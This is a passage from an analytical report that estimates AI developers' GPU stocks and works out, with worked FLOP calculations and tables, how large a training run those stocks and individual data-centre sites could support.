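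The Megaspeed case could move the estimate in the other direction. DonanımHaber's *Jensen Huang'ın ayrılışında Çin'e kaçırılan milyarlarca dolarlık çiplerin etkisi olabilir* repeats an unproven allegation, first reported by The Information, that Megaspeed's head helped move about 240,000 GPUs, worth up to $7.5 billion, to China. Megaspeed's known imports from 2022 to 2025 came to $4.6 billion, according to C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that traces illicit trade, and can't account for that many GPUs. If the allegation is true, other companies must have supplied many of the chips, or the count must include later shipments.

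Customs records provide a check on smuggling estimates that doesn't rely on indictments or sellers. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e at the Supermicro case's price per H100e. Some of the gap may have causes other than smuggling, but these records cover only one route, so the gap makes the lowest smuggling estimates harder to defend.

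Huawei's supply may grow sooner than IFP expected. IFP wrote in December 2025 that Huawei would not have a chip to match the H200 until the last quarter of 2027. The Korea Times reports that Huawei now says its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of plan. If this is the same chip, estimates for 2027 will need a new conversion factor as well as a new count, because each chip would add about 30% more H100e than a 910C.

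## How a stock of chips limits the largest training run

The more chips a developer can use, the more computing it can put into training a single model. Researchers count that computing in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are individual additions or multiplications. The size of a training run depends on four numbers:

training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilization × seconds

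The estimated limit on the largest run is proportional to the estimated number of chips, so if the chip count is 30% too high, the limit is also 30% too high.

### A check against Llama 3

Meta has published enough detail about one large run to test the formula. In 2024 it released Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the main stage of training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on up to 16,384 H100s. With all of them working, each GPU achieved about 400 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That is about 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion. At that speed, the time needed is:

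- 16,384 GPUs × 400 trillion = 6.55 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second
- 3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6.55 × 10¹⁸) = 5.8 million seconds, or 67 days

Meta spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, so interruptions would lengthen the 67 days to 75 at most. This is consistent with Meta's account of failures during one 54-day period of the run. The real run probably took somewhat longer, because Meta used only 8,192 GPUs for part of it.

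Outsiders can estimate the same total without information about the chips. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, which is also about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

Utilization of 40% for 90% of the time averages out to 36%. The calculations below use 35%, which assumes that a developer runs its chips about as well as Meta did.

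### The limit for OpenAI's whole fleet

OpenAI could use about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, judging by its electrical capacity. If it had put all of them on one model for 90 days, using 16-bit arithmetic, the result would be:

- 1.74 million × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ = 1.72 × 10²¹ FLOP per second at peak
- 35% of that is 6.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second
- 90 days is 7.78 million seconds, which gives 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP

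That is more than 100 times the computing used to train Llama 3 405B. But OpenAI also has to serve around a billion users. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half its computing for research and development and the rest for inference. The research half could have done about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days.

The table shows how the limit changes with each assumption.

| Assumption | Whole fleet, FLOP | Research half, FLOP |
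|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.7 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Fleet at the bottom of its 90% interval (1.25 million H100e) | 3.4 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Fleet at the top of its 90% interval (2.19 million H100e) | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 2.9 × 10²⁷ |
| 20% utilization | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 165 days | 8.6 × 10²⁷ | 4.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization | 9.4 × 10²⁷ | 4.7 × 10²⁷ |

Uncertainty about the number of chips changes the limit by less than 30% in either direction, but the length of the run and the number format can each change it by much more.

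An H100 can do twice as many operations per second in 8-bit as in 16-bit, though a model still needs the same number of operations. The gain in training is usually smaller, because developers keep some steps in more precise formats and moving data between chips still takes time. Denain and Wu (2026) use a peak 8-bit training speed about 1.5 times the 16-bit speed in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. With that ratio, OpenAI's whole fleet could do 7.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

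The figure of 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP applies to a run that started at the end of 2025, because OpenAI didn't have all these chips earlier. If its fleet grew smoothly during the year, by about 4.5-fold in total, it had an average of 1.45 million H100e over the last 90 days. A run that finished on 31 December could then have reached only 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

### The limit for a single site

The constant exchange of data in a training run is easiest within one site. The first phase of SpaceX's Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s, or about 278,000 H100e. In 90 days, on the same assumptions as before, it could do:

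278,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 35% × 7.78 million seconds = 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is about a sixth of the limit for OpenAI's whole fleet. The same calculation for other large sites, using the chip counts from earlier sections, gives:

| Site | Date | H100e | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene (OpenAI) | September 2025 | 250,000 | 6.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Colossus 2, first phase | October 2025 | 278,000 | 7.5 × 10²⁶ |
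| Project Rainier, Indiana (Anthropic) | End of 2025 | 470,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Project Rainier, Indiana (Anthropic) | Mid-2026 | 670,000 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Colossus 2, after its expansion | Mid-2026 | 1.1 million | 3.0 × 10²⁷ |

The mid-2026 figure for Project Rainier includes about 200,000 H100e that Epoch AI says Amazon added in the first half of the year. The last row overstates what SpaceXAI itself could do, because Anthropic rents part of Colossus 2.

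Ranking developers by their largest site gives a different order from ranking them by their whole fleet. OpenAI had about 50% more computing power than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but Anthropic's Indiana site was larger than OpenAI's Abilene site.

### Training across several sites

A developer can exceed the limit for one site by linking several. Meta's description of Llama 3 shows how training can be divided among GPUs. Meta split each calculation among the eight GPUs in a server and divided the model's layers among 16 servers. These 128 GPUs worked on one copy of the model and constantly exchanged data. Meta ran 128 such groups in parallel, each on different text. After every step, the groups combined their gradients, the adjustments each had calculated for the parameters.

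The exchange between groups tolerates delays best, so it is the natural one to send between sites. Suppose Meta had divided the Llama 3 run between two sites:

- One step covered about 16.8 million tokens and took about six seconds.
- The gradients for 405 billion parameters, at four bytes each, come to 1.6 trillion bytes.
- Each site would have to send that amount during every step, or about 2 trillion bits per second.

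Each connection between GPUs in Meta's cluster carried 400 billion bits per second, so the two sites would need about five times that capacity in each direction. Dedicated optical fibre can carry that much. Distance adds little delay because a signal crosses 1,000 kilometres of fibre in about five milliseconds.

Keeping that many chips busy is harder. Each training step for Llama 3 used 2,048 stretches of text. OpenAI's roughly 1.1 million physical GPUs would form about 8,600 groups of 128, so most groups would be idle. A developer with so many GPUs has to use more text per step or train a model large enough that each copy occupies more GPUs. Even at Meta's scale, doubling the GPUs from 8,192 to 16,384 without adding text to each step lowered utilization from 43% to 41%.

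Developers have trained single models across several sites. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, in several data centres, and OpenAI said the same of GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Neither said how many chips it used at each site, so these statements don't show that a developer could combine its whole fleet. AI 2027 estimates that in 2024 OpenAI had one cluster of about 100,000 H100s, and that its other chips, spread over at least three cloud companies, were probably too poorly connected to join it in a larger run.

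Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts many tasks and learns from the results, is easier to spread out because most of the computing goes into generating the attempts. The chips that do this need only an occasional updated copy of the model. But utilization is low. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning in the body of their article and 1 to 10% in its appendix, compared with 15 to 35% for earlier stages. At 10%, OpenAI's whole fleet would do 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days.

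### How much research computing goes into final runs

A developer uses its research chips for much more than training the models it releases. Epoch AI estimated from press reports on documents that investors had seen that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on computing for inference and about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced around that time, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo. These runs came to about $480 million, or 9.6% of the research budget. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, models that OpenAI never released and other research.

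The $5 billion total rests partly on an assumption. OpenAI reported $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, but it had spread the research cost over several years. Epoch assumed two years and therefore counted $2 billion. If OpenAI had spread the cost over four years, the total would be $7 billion and the final runs' share would be 7%. If it had not spread the cost at all, the share would be 12%.

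Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers that published their research spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs made up 12.3% of research computing at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. All three percentages are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations, because experiments usually achieve lower utilization.

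Applying OpenAI's 2024 share to 2025 gives a more realistic figure than the limits above:

- OpenAI had an average of about 900,000 H100e during 2025, again assuming smooth growth.
- Half of them, 450,000, did research and development.
- Final runs took 9.6% of that, equal to about 43,000 H100e working all year.
- At 35% utilization, these would do 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That total covers all of the year's final runs, and it is only a tenth of what the whole fleet could do in 90 days. The share could have changed in 2025, but it would have to be several times higher to bring a single run near the limit.

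AI 2027 assumed that a leading developer would spend 40% of its computing on training runs. Epoch's figures imply that final training runs used 7% of OpenAI's total computing, including inference, in 2024. AI 2027's category may include large experimental runs, which would explain some of the difference. Even so, choosing 7% or 40% changes the expected size of a run far more than any remaining uncertainty about OpenAI's chip count.

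### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

OpenAI probably used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which it released earlier the same year, even though its stock of chips was growing rapidly. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in method. Until 2024, developers typically put about 100 times as much computing into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as into the later stages of training. New reinforcement learning techniques then made the later stages much more productive. Epoch estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold and still get the same performance.

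Epoch argues that OpenAI would have needed more experiments, more training data for the later stages and more time to apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, while competitors were already ahead in areas such as coding. OpenAI's total spending on research computing still grew, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A growing fleet is therefore poor evidence that the next model took more computing to train. Epoch expected GPT-6 to take more computing than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI had learned to use the new techniques at a larger scale.

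Experiments also reduce the risk of wasting a long training run. In a podcast quoted by Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas argued that a developer should be sure its methods work before committing to a long run.

### Mixed chips, failures and the cost of waiting

The limit for a whole fleet assumes that all H100e are interchangeable. But in a joint run, the faster chips sit idle until the slower ones finish, unless the developer divides the work to match their speeds. About 63% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 came from Blackwells, which could have done 3.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days without the Hoppers. Anthropic's fleet is more mixed. Its 1.19 million H100e could in theory do 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in that time, but the Trainium2s, its largest group, could do only about 1.5 × 10²⁷ on their own.

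Failures become more frequent as a run grows. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, of which 419 were unexpected, or one about every three hours. Hardware problems caused about 78% of the unexpected ones. Since Meta lost less than 10% of its time, each interruption cost it at most 17 minutes on average. If GPUs failed at the same rate in larger runs, the intervals would be:

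| GPUs in the run | Time between unexpected failures |
|---|---|
| 16,384 (Llama 3) | 3 hours |
| 110,000 (Colossus 2, first phase) | 28 minutes |
| 1.1 million (OpenAI's fleet) | Less than 3 minutes |

If each failure lost 17 minutes, a run on 110,000 GPUs would spend more than a third of its time recovering, and one on 1.1 million would make almost no progress. Developers can reduce this loss with more reliable chips, faster restarts or software that keeps training without the failed machines. Even so, Meta's utilization might not hold for a run 67 times as large.

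A developer could also use the same chips for longer, but its fleet would keep growing in the meantime. At OpenAI's 2025 growth rate, a fleet grows 45% in 90 days. Suppose a developer has 180 days before it must release a model. Training on today's chips for all 180 days provides twice the computing of a 90-day run on those chips, while waiting 90 days and then training on the larger fleet for 90 days provides 1.45 times as much as that 90-day run. The second plan provides about a quarter less training computing than the first, but it leaves all the chips free for experiments and customers during the first 90 days, and the developer can apply what it learns from the experiments to the final run.

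Meta's training run for Llama 4 Behemoth, which it disclosed in 2025 and which used 32,000 GPUs, shows the combined effect of these reasons. Epoch AI's preliminary estimate is that the training used 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 248,000 H100e available to Meta's AI lab at the end of 2024 could have done nearly 13 times as much computation in 90 days.

### The largest known runs

The largest training run in Epoch AI's data is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column of the table shows how long each run would take on the first phase of Colossus 2, at 35% utilization and in 16-bit arithmetic.

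| Model | Estimated training FLOP | Days on 278,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 60 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 18 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 8 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 6 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3 |

All of these runs would fit within the 90-day limit for a single site. Grok 4's training run used about two-thirds of that limit, or about a ninth of the limit for OpenAI's whole fleet.

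Some of these estimates are weak. Epoch labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative and thinks the true figure was probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. It inferred GPT-4.5's training compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tests this method on models with known training compute, the estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

For GPT-4.5, Epoch's own hardware estimates imply a much larger run than the benchmark figure does. In its work on OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At 35% utilization, that gives 1.1 to 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a middle value of about 2.3 × 10²⁶. To match the benchmark figure, utilization would have to be only about 10% with the middle values, or 21% with the smallest cluster and the shortest run. The hardware figure seems more believable, and it strengthens the case that GPT-5 took less computing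 than GPT-4.5.

These records probably omit the largest recent runs, since Epoch AI said in May 2026 that it had limited data on closed models after early 2025. The computing used in frontier training runs had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace had continued after Grok 3's release in February 2025, the largest run would have reached 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by February 2026. The research half of OpenAI's fleet could do that much computing in 90 days, but it is three times the limit for the first phase of Colossus 2. A run of that size was therefore possible, but it would have needed a larger site, several linked sites or much more time.

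AI 2027 had forecast an even larger run, of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, between July 2025 and February 2026. OpenAI may have had enough chips for a run near that size. If its fleet kept growing at its 2025 rate, 40% of the fleet at 30% utilization could have done about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP over those eight months. The doubtful part of the forecast is that a single run would use 40% of the fleet.

### When a chip count can rule out a run

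To rule out a claimed run, an estimator should choose every assumption in the claim's favour. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, that could mean assuming 2.19 million H100e, 8-bit arithmetic, 50% utilization and 180 days without interruption, which gives about 3.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That total would be enough to reject a claim that OpenAI had finished a run of 10²⁹ FLOP in 2025. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would be unlikely but not impossible.

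The test is more precise for a developer whose chips are mostly at one site with known installation dates. The estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 equals about 15.4 million H100-days at 35% utilization. Colossus 1 opened in September 2024 with 100,000 GPUs and had 200,000 by February 2025, when xAI released the model. If the extra GPUs arrived steadily, xAI would have needed the whole site for about four months. The estimate is therefore possible, but one three times as high would have required 8-bit training or much better utilization. The 4.6 × 10²⁶ figure also implies that xAI, unlike OpenAI, put nearly all its chips into one model.

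The test fails if the estimator counts only the chips the developer owns. In 2024 xAI trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle. Epoch estimates that the run used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take 50 days on those chips. An estimator who counted only the chips xAI owned before Colossus opened would have concluded that the run was impossible.

Uncertainty about the type of chip can also make it unclear how large a training run a company could do. DeepSeek is said to have 50,000 Hoppers, though the figure is disputed. A run the size of Grok 4 would take about 11 months on that many chips if they were all H100s and six years if they were all H20s.

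Chip counts are of little use for checking whether a large developer has crossed regulators' compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Over 90 days, a training run of that size takes about 3,700 H100s, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 37,000. Each of the five developers in Epoch AI's data had access to more than half a million H100e at the end of 2025, so their chip counts can't show which of them trained such models, or how many. Epoch projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027.
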